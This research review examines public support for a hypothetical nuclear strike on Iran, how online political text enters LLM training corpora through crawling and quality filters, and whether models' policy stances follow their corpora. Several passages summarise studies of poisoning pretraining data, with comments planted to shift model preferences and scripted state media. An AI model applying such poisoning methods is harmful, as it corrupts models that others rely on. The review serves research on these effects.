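In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) presented the public with a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a news story about an imaginary war. Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship, Congress declares war, and the invasion stalls after more than 10,000 American deaths. The president can march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Iran's second-largest city to force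 a surrender.

According to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion when the strike was expected to kill 100,000 civilians. When other respondents read about a conventional attack with the same death toll, 67% preferred it to the invasion. Most people did not prefer the nuclear strike when it was expected to kill 2 million civilians, the only version without majority support on this question. Even so, 60% said they would approve of it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The approval question asked whether people would back the president's decision even if they would have chosen differently, so the approval and preference figures aren't interchangeable.

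Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, also describes a version with a third choice, a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. Support for bombing the city was lower than in the two-option version, but 40.3% still chose it, while 41.1% chose the deal.

In a replication, Carpenter and Montgomery surveyed 2,500 people through YouGov and let some of them answer the Iran question in their own words. Most of these respondents rejected both the strike and the ground war. UMass Amherst reports that they wanted negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets instead. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of an attack. Respondents who read legal and ethical arguments were much less willing to support the strike, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*.

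Results from other versions of the experiment vary with the sample and the details of the story. In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row* (2020), Slovic, Mertz and colleagues gave the original story to 444 people recruited online, half Democrats and half Republicans. Only 34% approved of the strike, and approval was almost the same whether the expected death toll was 100,000 or 2 million. The sample wasn't representative. Its average age was 35, and older people had been more supportive in the 2015 survey, which may explain some of the difference.

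*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. Its 2,957 respondents, also recruited online, included equal numbers of men and women and similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of a strike as the expected troop losses rose. Support was lower when the story mentioned only political tension at home than when it predicted 100 deaths. Respondents later had to choose among the ground war and two nuclear strikes, one expected to kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. People who would otherwise have rejected the smaller strike could see it as a lesser evil than the larger one.

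Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37% and 54% of people supported a nuclear strike even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents didn't have to consider nuclear retaliation by the target.

A model that matched public opinion would therefore not necessarily show restraint. If it reproduced the distribution of 2015 answers to the two-option question, it would choose the nuclear strike in 56% of runs, and if it always gave the most common answer, it would choose the strike every time. So a model's use of a nuclear weapon in a simulation is not, by itself, evidence that extreme online text has moved it away from public opinion.

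### Comparing posts with polls

The survey experiments on nuclear weapons and political murder did not collect what respondents write online, so they can't show whether posts about a war are more hawkish than the public. The toxicity scores of Facebook comments can't show this either.

A direct comparison of surveys and online posts would start with one event, such as a missile strike, and a representative poll on whether the government should retaliate. Researchers would collect posts from the same country in the same week and code each one for its answer to the poll's question. They would have to count words as well as authors. The coding would be difficult because someone who writes "Make them pay" might want sanctions, an air raid or an invasion, and many posts about the strike would take no position on retaliation.

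Violent wording alone would not show that the online writers were unusual. When Sagan and Valentino asked a representative sample to explain their survey answers, one respondent wrote "Kill the cockroaches", according to Preble.

Without such a comparison, it is uncertain even whether support for using nuclear weapons is higher in online text or in surveys. Online text about nuclear weapons includes survivors' accounts, histories of Hiroshima and arguments for disarmament as well as calls to use the bomb. It could show less support for a nuclear strike than surveys in which people have to choose between a strike and the deaths of 20,000 of their own soldiers.

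### Public opinion, expert judgment or law?

To find out whether online text has skewed a model, researchers have to compare its answers with the public's. The comparison is fair only if both answer the same question with the same options. There is also a democratic argument for using public opinion as a standard for what a model should recommend. Citizens fight and pay for their country's wars, and they did not choose the developers or experts who would otherwise set the standard.

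One weakness of this standard is that public opinion changes. Stanford News reports that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but only 46% still thought it right in 2015. Another weakness is that the polls usually leave out the people under attack. For example, the Iran experiments asked Americans whether to kill Iranian civilians.

Experts know more than the public about what weapons do and how an adversary might respond. Respondents in the 2015 survey had little such help, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the story gave them no advice from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. But experts can disagree, and they have few real nuclear crises to check their judgment against.

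*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to turn expertise into a standard for judging language models' answers. International relations experts wrote and reviewed the test's 151 scenarios but supplied no correct answers. The test can show that a model recommends nuclear threats more often for one country than for another, but not whether the difference is a mistake, since the two countries may have good reasons to act differently. To learn what experts would choose, researchers need to have experts answer the same questions or play the same war games as the models.

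Law and ethics set limits that don't depend on majority opinion. Washington Monthly notes that the nuclear strike in the Iran story would violate international law, whatever share of the public preferred it. More than 80% of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents agreed that civilians should never be a target, but Sagan describes the public's commitment to this principle as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". This is a reason to hold a model to the principle instead of to the public's answer in a crisis.

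Some rules are specific enough to use in grading a model's answers. Sagan has proposed a principle of "nuclear necessity" for American policy, under which the United States would never target civilians and would never use a nuclear weapon on a military target that advanced conventional weapons could destroy. A grader could apply the rule about civilians to the Iran story without knowing anything about public opinion, but would need an expert to judge what conventional weapons can do.

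Legal limits still leave many choices open. A government may have several lawful ways to respond to an attack, such as negotiating, imposing sanctions or striking a military base. If a model always recommended the strike, its advice could be lawful and still be more aggressive than what most people or experts would recommend. For advice on using force, it makes sense to apply the legal limits first, then use expert and public judgment to assess the remaining choices.

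## How much online discussion reaches the training corpus

Most of what people post online never becomes training text. A crawler has to reach the page, a program has to extract the words from it, and filters then discard most of the result. In the formula for a group's share of the corpus, these steps determine s, the chance that a word survives. They change political argument's share only if it survives at a different rate from other text, such as recipes and product pages.

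Developers of commercial models publish little about these steps, so the measurements come from open corpora. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. It holds over 250 billion pages gathered since 2007 (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*).

### From comment to corpus

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed comments through each step. They were studying deliberate manipulation, but their measurements also apply to ordinary comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found code left by comment platforms such as WordPress and Disqus on 3.4% of them.

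The researchers then replaced the real comments in copies of these pages with short test comments, averaging 37.5 words. An extraction program converted each page to plain text and removed menus and other boilerplate. The pages then went through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus of the open model Olmo 3. The first filters apply simple rules, such as a blocklist of web addresses and limits on document length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. Another keeps only English pages. Finally, a quality filter scores each page and applies a separate cutoff for each topic.

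| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a detectable comment platform | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters passed 5.5% of the pages with test comments, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their natural comments. At the rate for natural comments, about 0.18% of crawled pages, or one in 570, bring comments into the corpus (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018).

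The 7.2% is the share of pages with comments that pass the filters, not their share of the finished corpus. The corpus share also depends on how many pages without comments pass, and the filters discard most of those too. If pages without comments also passed 7.2% of the time, pages with comments would make up about 2.4% of the documents in the corpus. If they passed half as often, the share would be nearly 5%. If all of them passed, it would be about 0.18%, which is still more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. These figures count documents rather than words, and a page may consist of a long article with one comment underneath.

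English comments are more likely to get through than the table suggests, because the language filter presumably removes mostly non-English pages. If the other filters treat all languages alike, about 14% of English pages with test comments get through (0.288 × 0.471).

These filters score each page as a whole, so a comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. Replacing the real comments with test comments made no significant difference to extraction or quality filtering. One page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score almost 300 times the cutoff. An extreme comment under a sober article is probably about as likely to get through as a mild one, unless the developer also filters individual sentences.

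The measurement covers only one set of filters. It also relies on Common Crawl's copies of web pages, which record each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. These copies lack comments that scripts load, although a commercial developer's crawler may collect them.

### Blogs, forums and opinion pages

The 3.4% leaves out many of the places where people argue about politics. The scan looked for comment software, and about 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a system for building websites. Two common forum programs, phpBB and vBulletin, each appeared on less than 1%. These percentages are approximate because they come from a table whose page totals don't match the main text. The scan could also miss a forum that runs on its own software, as Reddit does. In an editorial or a political blog post, the article itself is the opinion, but the scan only detects whether readers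 can comment below it.

The prevalence of WordPress also limits how well the evidence about people who post applies here, because those studies covered Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. People who comment on WordPress sites may differ from the public in other ways, or by a different amount.

Wettig and colleagues did a broader analysis, classifying every page in their 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They used a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label a sample of pages by topic and format, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time.

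The topic "politics" includes social issues, campaigns, legislation, geopolitics, protests and activism. The format "comment section" includes discussion forums, because the models had trouble telling the two apart. Each page gets only its most prominent topic and format, so a news story with a few comments underneath would normally count as a news article. The next table shows how much of the text falls into the categories most relevant to political opinion, before and after two widely used quality filters. The rows overlap because politics is a topic and the others are formats.

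| Type of page | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Editorials, essays and similar nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

Personal blogs make up almost three times as much of the cleaned text as comment sections do. Many blogs are about travel or cooking, and many forums are about cars. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent, so one can estimate the amount of political text in each format by multiplying the format's share by the share of text about politics. Political comment sections would then make up about 0.7% of the cleaned text, political blogs 1.8%, and political editorials and essays 0.5%.

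Together that is about 3%, or 6 billion tokens. The same calculation gives about 2.9% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 6.1% after the DCLM filter. These estimates are rough because politics may attract more comments than other topics, and topic and format may be less independent after filtering. They still suggest that blogs matter more than comment sections as a source of political opinion, and that the choice of filter can double the total.

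### What quality filters select

The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that predicts how educational another model would rate a page. Filtering raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% but hardly changes the share of text about politics, so a larger share of the remaining political text is probably explanatory.

The DCLM filter raises the share of text about politics and the share from comment sections by about half each, and cuts the share from news articles by more than half. News articles supply slightly more text than comment sections before filtering, but comment sections supply more than three times as much as news articles afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text therefore gets proportionally more of people's reactions to events and less reporting of those events.

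The filter's training examples may explain why so much discussion survives. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained the filter on about 400,000 documents, half positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts in ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. The filter learned which words and pairs of neighboring words distinguish the two sets, and the researchers kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

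A forum reply that patiently explains something resembles the filter's positive examples, while a short news report or product listing doesn't. The filter doesn't check whether an explanation is true or its conclusion moderate. It may therefore discard a comment like "Make them pay" and keep a well-organized argument for bombing a neighboring country. If so, it would reduce toxicity without reducing extremity skew, but the figures above can't confirm this because they show only how many comment pages survive.

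Much of the DCLM filter's effect seems to come from which pages it picks within each topic and format. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on randomly chosen pages, with topics and formats in the same proportions as in the filter's output. This recovered only 35% of the filter's benefit on standard tests, compared with 84% for FineWeb-Edu. It is an open question whether the political comments the DCLM filter picks are more hawkish than the ones it rejects.

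Li and colleagues chose these training examples because models trained on the selected text did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average score on their core set of tasks was 41.0 with these examples, compared with 35.7 when the positive examples came from Wikipedia. The extra politics and discussion appear to be a by-product of this choice.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the DCLM filter as widely used and reports that it also keeps too little text about programming. Models trained on the filter's selection were worse at predicting computer code than models trained on a more varied selection, even after the researchers added a separate collection of code. The DCLM-trained models did better on general language tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would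 have missed the problem. A change in the mix of political opinions could go unnoticed in the same way.

The term "quality" suggests a neutral standard. Soldaini and colleagues reject this, and call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

### Reddit's votes as a filter

Some developers add forum posts to a corpus directly instead of relying on crawled pages. Soldaini and colleagues did this for Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens that draws on 378 million Reddit posts from December 2005 to March 2023. Reddit supplies 89 billion tokens, or 2.9% of the corpus, about 20 times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks together.

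Four rules determine which posts get in:

- Comments need at least 500 characters and opening posts at least 400. Nothing may exceed 40,000.
- Comments need at least 3 votes, counted as votes for minus votes against.
- Posts that authors deleted, moderators removed or authors marked as "over 18" are out.
- So is everything from 26,123 forums that Reddit banned or that contain a lot of sexual or otherwise explicit material.

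The 500-character minimum, around 80 or 90 words, removes slogans and one-line insults, leaving comments from people willing to write a full paragraph. People who write that much about politics probably care about it more than average and may hold stronger opinions, but Soldaini and colleagues did not test this.

The Dolma paper gives two reasons for excluding Reddit comments with low vote scores: they are more often buried deep in a thread, and they are more likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges. The second reason suggests that votes filter out hostility. That is open to some doubt, because in the Facebook study by Kim and colleagues, likes rose with toxicity until a comment was quite inflammatory.

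Votes also come from a particular forum's readers. Suppose 80% of a forum's members favor a military strike and write 80% of the comments. Ten members vote on each comment, eight of whom favor the strike, and everyone votes for the comments they agree with and against the rest. A comment supporting the strike gets a score of 8 − 2 = 6, and a comment opposing it gets −6. The rule keeps all the supporting comments and none of the opposing ones, so support for the strike rises from 80% of the comments to 100%.

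If a pacifist forum of the same size has the reverse proportions, the two forums together are evenly split before and after the rule is applied, so there is no directional skew. But the rule removes comments from people who disagreed with their own forum and from anyone whose compromise annoyed both sides. This could create extremity skew even if every remaining comment were polite.

In practice, people also reward jokes and useful information, and a good argument can win votes from opponents. The size of the effect in Dolma is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the opinions in the posts before and after the rule is applied.

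Excluding banned forums removes whole communities that Reddit found unacceptable, including their polite posts, but it does not remove hostile comments in ordinary forums. Those comments matter because most of the abusive accounts in the Reddit study by Kumar and colleagues had posted only a handful of toxic comments each. Dolma also removes text that a classifier scores as hateful, a kind of filter discussed in a later section.

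Dolma treats every post as a separate document because Soldaini and colleagues found that this gave better test results than keeping threads together. A comment therefore appears without the post it answers, which leaves a model less context for telling speakers apart. In a longer comment, a line such as "They deserve everything that is coming to them" might refer to a football team or a city under siege.

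### Repetition and rewriting in a newer corpus

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent recipe from the same institute. The pretraining sources are web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematical text and Wikipedia, with no separate Reddit collection. Online discussion gets into pretraining mainly through web pages that pass the filters in the first table.

How much a page that passes the filters counts in training now also depends on its topic. The developers trained many small models on different mixtures of topics, predicted which mixture would give the best test results, and used that one. That mixture greatly increases the share of science, technology and software. The other topics therefore make up a smaller share overall, though the share of politics may not have shrunk.

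They also repeat pages with high quality scores. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times, so a forum thread in the top 5% has seven times the weight of one that appears once. With repetition, s in the corpus formula becomes the average number of copies of a word, which can be greater than one. If pages with one style of political argument tended to score higher, repetition would further increase that style's share of the corpus.

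Midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training, also uses Reddit data. It uses 100 billion carefully selected tokens, 5.9% of which come from a dataset called Reddit to Flashcards. To create it, the developers chose forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their replies as multiple-choice questions. They wanted to improve general knowledge, and in a trial, adding the dataset raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 3 points. This use of Reddit is very different from Dolma's, because the choice of forums probably excludes most political quarrels and the question format removes the writers' tone.

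Rewriting doesn't reliably remove opinions. Graf and colleagues took 300 pages with comments that favored one of two similar things and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the text in the style of Wikipedia. The paraphrase kept the commenters' claim on 65% of the pages. Paraphrasing can turn a partisan remark into neutral-sounding prose with the same message. A toxicity classifier would probably rate the new version as less toxic, and a model would have fewer cues that the claim came from a comment section.

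### What commercial developers disclose

No comparable account exists for the models most people use. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, including its size. Li and colleagues made a similar complaint about Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose developers release the parameters but not the training data.

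Reddit has influenced commercial models since at least 2019, when OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page qualified if a post linking to it had received at least 3 points from users' votes. Most of the pages were on other sites, and OpenAI was not trying to collect Reddit comments.

In 2024, Reddit announced agreements that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and Google mentioned training as one possible use. That year X, formerly Twitter, began using public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, unless users opted out. These arrangements gave the companies access to the posts, but they don't show how much of the text ended up in a training corpus, because companies can also use such access to let a chatbot look up recent posts when it answers a question.

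The announcements omit most of the inputs to the corpus formula: the number of tokens, the forums or accounts they came from, the filters, and how often the developer repeated the text. If a developer trained on all public posts on X without reweighting them, the concentration of political tweets that Pew found on Twitter would carry over into that part of the corpus. Limiting the number of posts per account would reduce this concentration, but outsiders can't tell whether any developer does so.

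### Can a small share change a model?

Even if political opinion makes up only about 3% of the web text, and hostile or extreme opinion a fraction of that, the amount may be enough to affect a model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favoring one of two rival brands. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training text, base models of every size chose the favored brand about 20 percentage points more often than models trained without them.

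The researchers then gave the models instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example dialogues, which included none of the one-sided text. About 40% of the shift remained in the 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% remained in the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models. Ordinary post-training can evidently remove much of a preference even when it isn't designed to. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the remaining effect may not keep shrinking in larger ones.

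The experiment shows that a small share of a corpus can shift a base model's output when all of it favors the same side. Political comments on the web take many sides, so any skew in one direction depends on the imbalance between them. A corpus also contains much other text about war and punishment, from histories to court judgments, but may contain few direct comparisons of two car makers. The same amount of one-sided text might therefore shift a model's view of a war much less than its choice between Citroën and Renault.

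## Do models' policy positions follow the corpus or the public?

To find out whether a model takes its policy positions from its corpus, researchers need to compare the views of the documents, the model and the public on the same questions. Where the documents and the public agree, a model that matches one also matches the other, so researchers can tell which one the model follows only from questions on which they differ.

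### Thirty-two Supreme Court questions

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with an existing survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans answered each question by choosing either the Court's position or an alternative. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

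The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, using six versions of each prompt and sampling five answers per version. A model's position on a case was the share of its 30 answers that sided with the Court.

They also measured the positions of five public corpora: Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile. For each case, they searched each corpus for the parties' names and keywords such as "lethal injection", and kept documents of up to about 4,000 words. Meta's Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it), or marked it as unrelated. The average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was the corpus's position on the case. On a small sample, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's.

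Every model, corpus and group of respondents now had a list of 32 numbers, one per case, and the researchers calculated the correlations between these lists. Two versions of the open model OLMo correlated with Dolma, their own pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. At 0.63, the corpus's positions account for about 40% of the variation in the model's positions across cases (0.63² ≈ 0.40). Neither version correlated significantly with the public. The OLMo results are the strongest evidence because the researchers had only an approximation of the other models' training text, or no information about it.

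A model can correlate more strongly with its corpus than with the public by chance. The usual test for comparing two correlations assumes that they come from separate data, but here both use the same 32 answers from the model. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the corpus and the public correlate with each other. For example, a model might correlate at 0.6 with its corpus and at 0.3 with the public. With 32 questions, the test statistic must reach about 2.05 for that difference to be significant. It is about 3.4 if the corpus and the public correlate at 0.8, but only about 1.6 if they correlate at 0.2.

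By this test, GPT-4o and both OLMo versions were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to the human groups. Three other models did not fit the pattern:

- Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the nearest public equivalent of its corpus, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The test could not tell these two apart.
- T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole. The test showed that it was closer to the public than to the Court, but not that it was closer to the public than to any corpus.
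- BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with any of the three corpora above. It is multilingual, and Xu and colleagues suggest that its positions may come from text in other languages.

The views in the corpora were similar to one another but differed from those of the survey respondents. Four of the cases concern punishment or the detention of suspected terrorists. The appendix gives the public's answers and Dolma's average rating for each of these four.

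| The Court's decision | Public agreeing | Average rating in Dolma (3 = neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal injection is constitutional | 79% | 2.25 |
| The government may hold dangerous sex offenders after their sentences end | 55% | 2.21 |
| Judges may sentence juveniles to life without parole without finding them beyond reform | 29% | 4.01 |
| The military trials planned for Guantánamo detainees were unlawful | 30% | 3.17 |

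In three of the four cases, the documents leaned towards the less punitive side and most of the public did not. The reverse was true for life sentences for juveniles. This is weak evidence, because the rating of a single case depends on the search keywords. For example, a search for "capital punishment" also finds essays against executions in general, whose authors may have no view on whether lethal injection is constitutional. Still, the ratings don't support the assumption that web text is always harsher than the public.

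### Left and right in the training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues took broader samples. They drew random documents from the training data of three open model families, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
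|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference data | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

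Only about 5.4% of the documents in the first four rows took a side. This is compatible with Wettig and colleagues' finding that 7.9% of cleaned web text is about politics, since a page about politics can be neutral. On a test set of American news articles, the classifiers recognized 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

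These ratios compare left with right, and the study did not survey the public, so they don't establish that the corpus leans further left or right than the public does. A corpus with 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one would match a population with the same ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning people.

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including the welfare state, migration, environmental protection, and law and order. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting guides, such as the statement that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. The researchers used 72 versions of each statement and drew 30 answers to each version. They also counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O), and calculated the documents' stance as (S − O)/(S + O). If 60 documents support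 a policy and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2.

Stances in the training data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88 on average. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the various stages of Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2, and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.93, which includes zero. Pythia gave many invalid answers, which may explain its weaker result.

Law and order had the weakest signal. Most of the datasets and most of the models leaned only slightly on it, if at all. The document classifier also made the most false identifications on this issue, with 69% of its labels correct. The documents may be balanced, or classification errors may hide a lean. The eight issues did not include the use of military force.

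### Why a correlation of 0.88 doesn't establish cause

Each of these correlations is calculated from eight data points, one per issue, so the confidence interval is wide even for the Olmo 3 base model. One unusual issue can change the result considerably.

The eight issues aren't independent either. People who favor a larger welfare state also tend to favor environmental protection and oppose restrictions on migration, and political text follows the same pattern. Any left-leaning model's positions will therefore correlate with those in any left-leaning corpus. A model whose positions came entirely from human ratings of its answers could correlate highly with web text it was never trained on.

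It is even harder to identify where a model's positions come from because the corpora are so similar. The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the second at 0.77 or more. GPT-4o, for example, correlated with Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data.

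Both studies also used language models to read the documents. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as a rater, and it was also one of the eight models they tested. If a rater's own leaning affects how it reads ambiguous documents, the measured stance of the corpus shifts towards the views of models in general, which inflates the correlation between the two.

A correlation also ignores the size of the stances. Suppose a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, although the model is three times as one-sided as its corpus. So even a very high correlation can't show that a model is as moderate, or as extreme, as the text it learned from.

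Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association and say it doesn't show that changing the data would change the model proportionally. Researchers would have to change the data to test that.

### Experiments that change the text

An early experiment of this kind used RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that are now long out of date. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, making six corpora of similar size. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued pretraining both models on each corpus and gave the resulting models the Political Compass, a 62-statement test that yields an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

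Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text changed it by 0.64.

More recent work by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used a larger model and a better comparison. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

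- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted,
- other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates,
- a random sample of Chinese web text.

They then gave each model ordinary post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favorable, but by less. The two sets of news articles covered the same events, so the difference in their effects must come from how the articles were written. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on web text answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called the country a democracy. The researchers replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

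The same study shows that a group's share of a corpus can be much higher on some subjects than it is overall. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The corpus formula from the first section therefore has to be applied separately to each subject. A model learns about a particular border dispute mostly from the text that discusses it, and a group that writes one word in a thousand overall could write a quarter of that text.

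In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (November 2026) trained two copies of a model on different versions of the same 52,304 articles. One copy was trained on the Wikipedia versions and the other on the versions in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Each copy then debated political propositions with simulated users, and the researchers recorded how often it accepted a user's argument.

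After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The users being compared defended the same position for different reasons. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. The experiment therefore measured which kind of political reasoning the model accepted, not its own policy positions.

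Together, these experiments leave little doubt that political text can shift a model's answers in either direction. They are weaker evidence of how much of an existing model's politics comes from pretraining, because all three took a model that was already trained and trained it further on concentrated political text. In an ordinary corpus, such text makes up a few percent of the total and is scattered among everything else. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

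### Moderate averages and partisan positions

How far a model seems from the public also depends on which people and questions researchers use for comparison. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scales as three groups of Americans. The models voted on 1,221 bills from Congress, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey with 60,000 respondents. The researchers prompted the models to act as a legislator, a justice or a voter, depending on the task.

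Most models fell between the two parties in Congress on the main partisan dimension, and all the models were to the left of the moderate conservative justices. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The models had been answering as pretend voters, which may amount to predicting what voters say, a task covered in the next section. When the researchers instead asked directly whether the model supported each policy, most of the models that still answered gave similar answers.

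A model's overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion, but a strongly conservative one on policing. To compare this inconsistency with that of voters, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for one who splits evenly.

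The median voter had a variance of 0.79, which corresponds to taking the same side on about 73% of the questions. The models averaged 0.60, or roughly 82%, almost the same as strong partisans (0.61). Mixed positions are therefore normal among people, and the models' positions were somewhat less mixed than the typical voter's. A model's combination of liberal views on abortion and conservative views on policing doesn't require an explanation from its training data.

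Aldahoul and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of three models. On the survey questions, the base versions were mostly near the political center, while the post-trained versions were all close to the average strong Democrat. They conclude that the partisan lean comes mainly from post-training. This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found that the Olmo 3 base model already took the same sides as its post-trained versions.

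Both findings could be right. Ceron and colleagues also found that base models' stances were weak, and correlation doesn't measure how strong a stance is. For example, if a base model had stances of +0.1 and −0.1 and its post-trained version had +0.8 and −0.8, both would correlate equally well with the corpus, but only the post-trained model would look partisan on a scale that measures distance from the center. Pretraining may determine the direction of a model's stances and post-training most of their strength. However, the two studies tested different models, and a base model can also score near the center because its answers are erratic.

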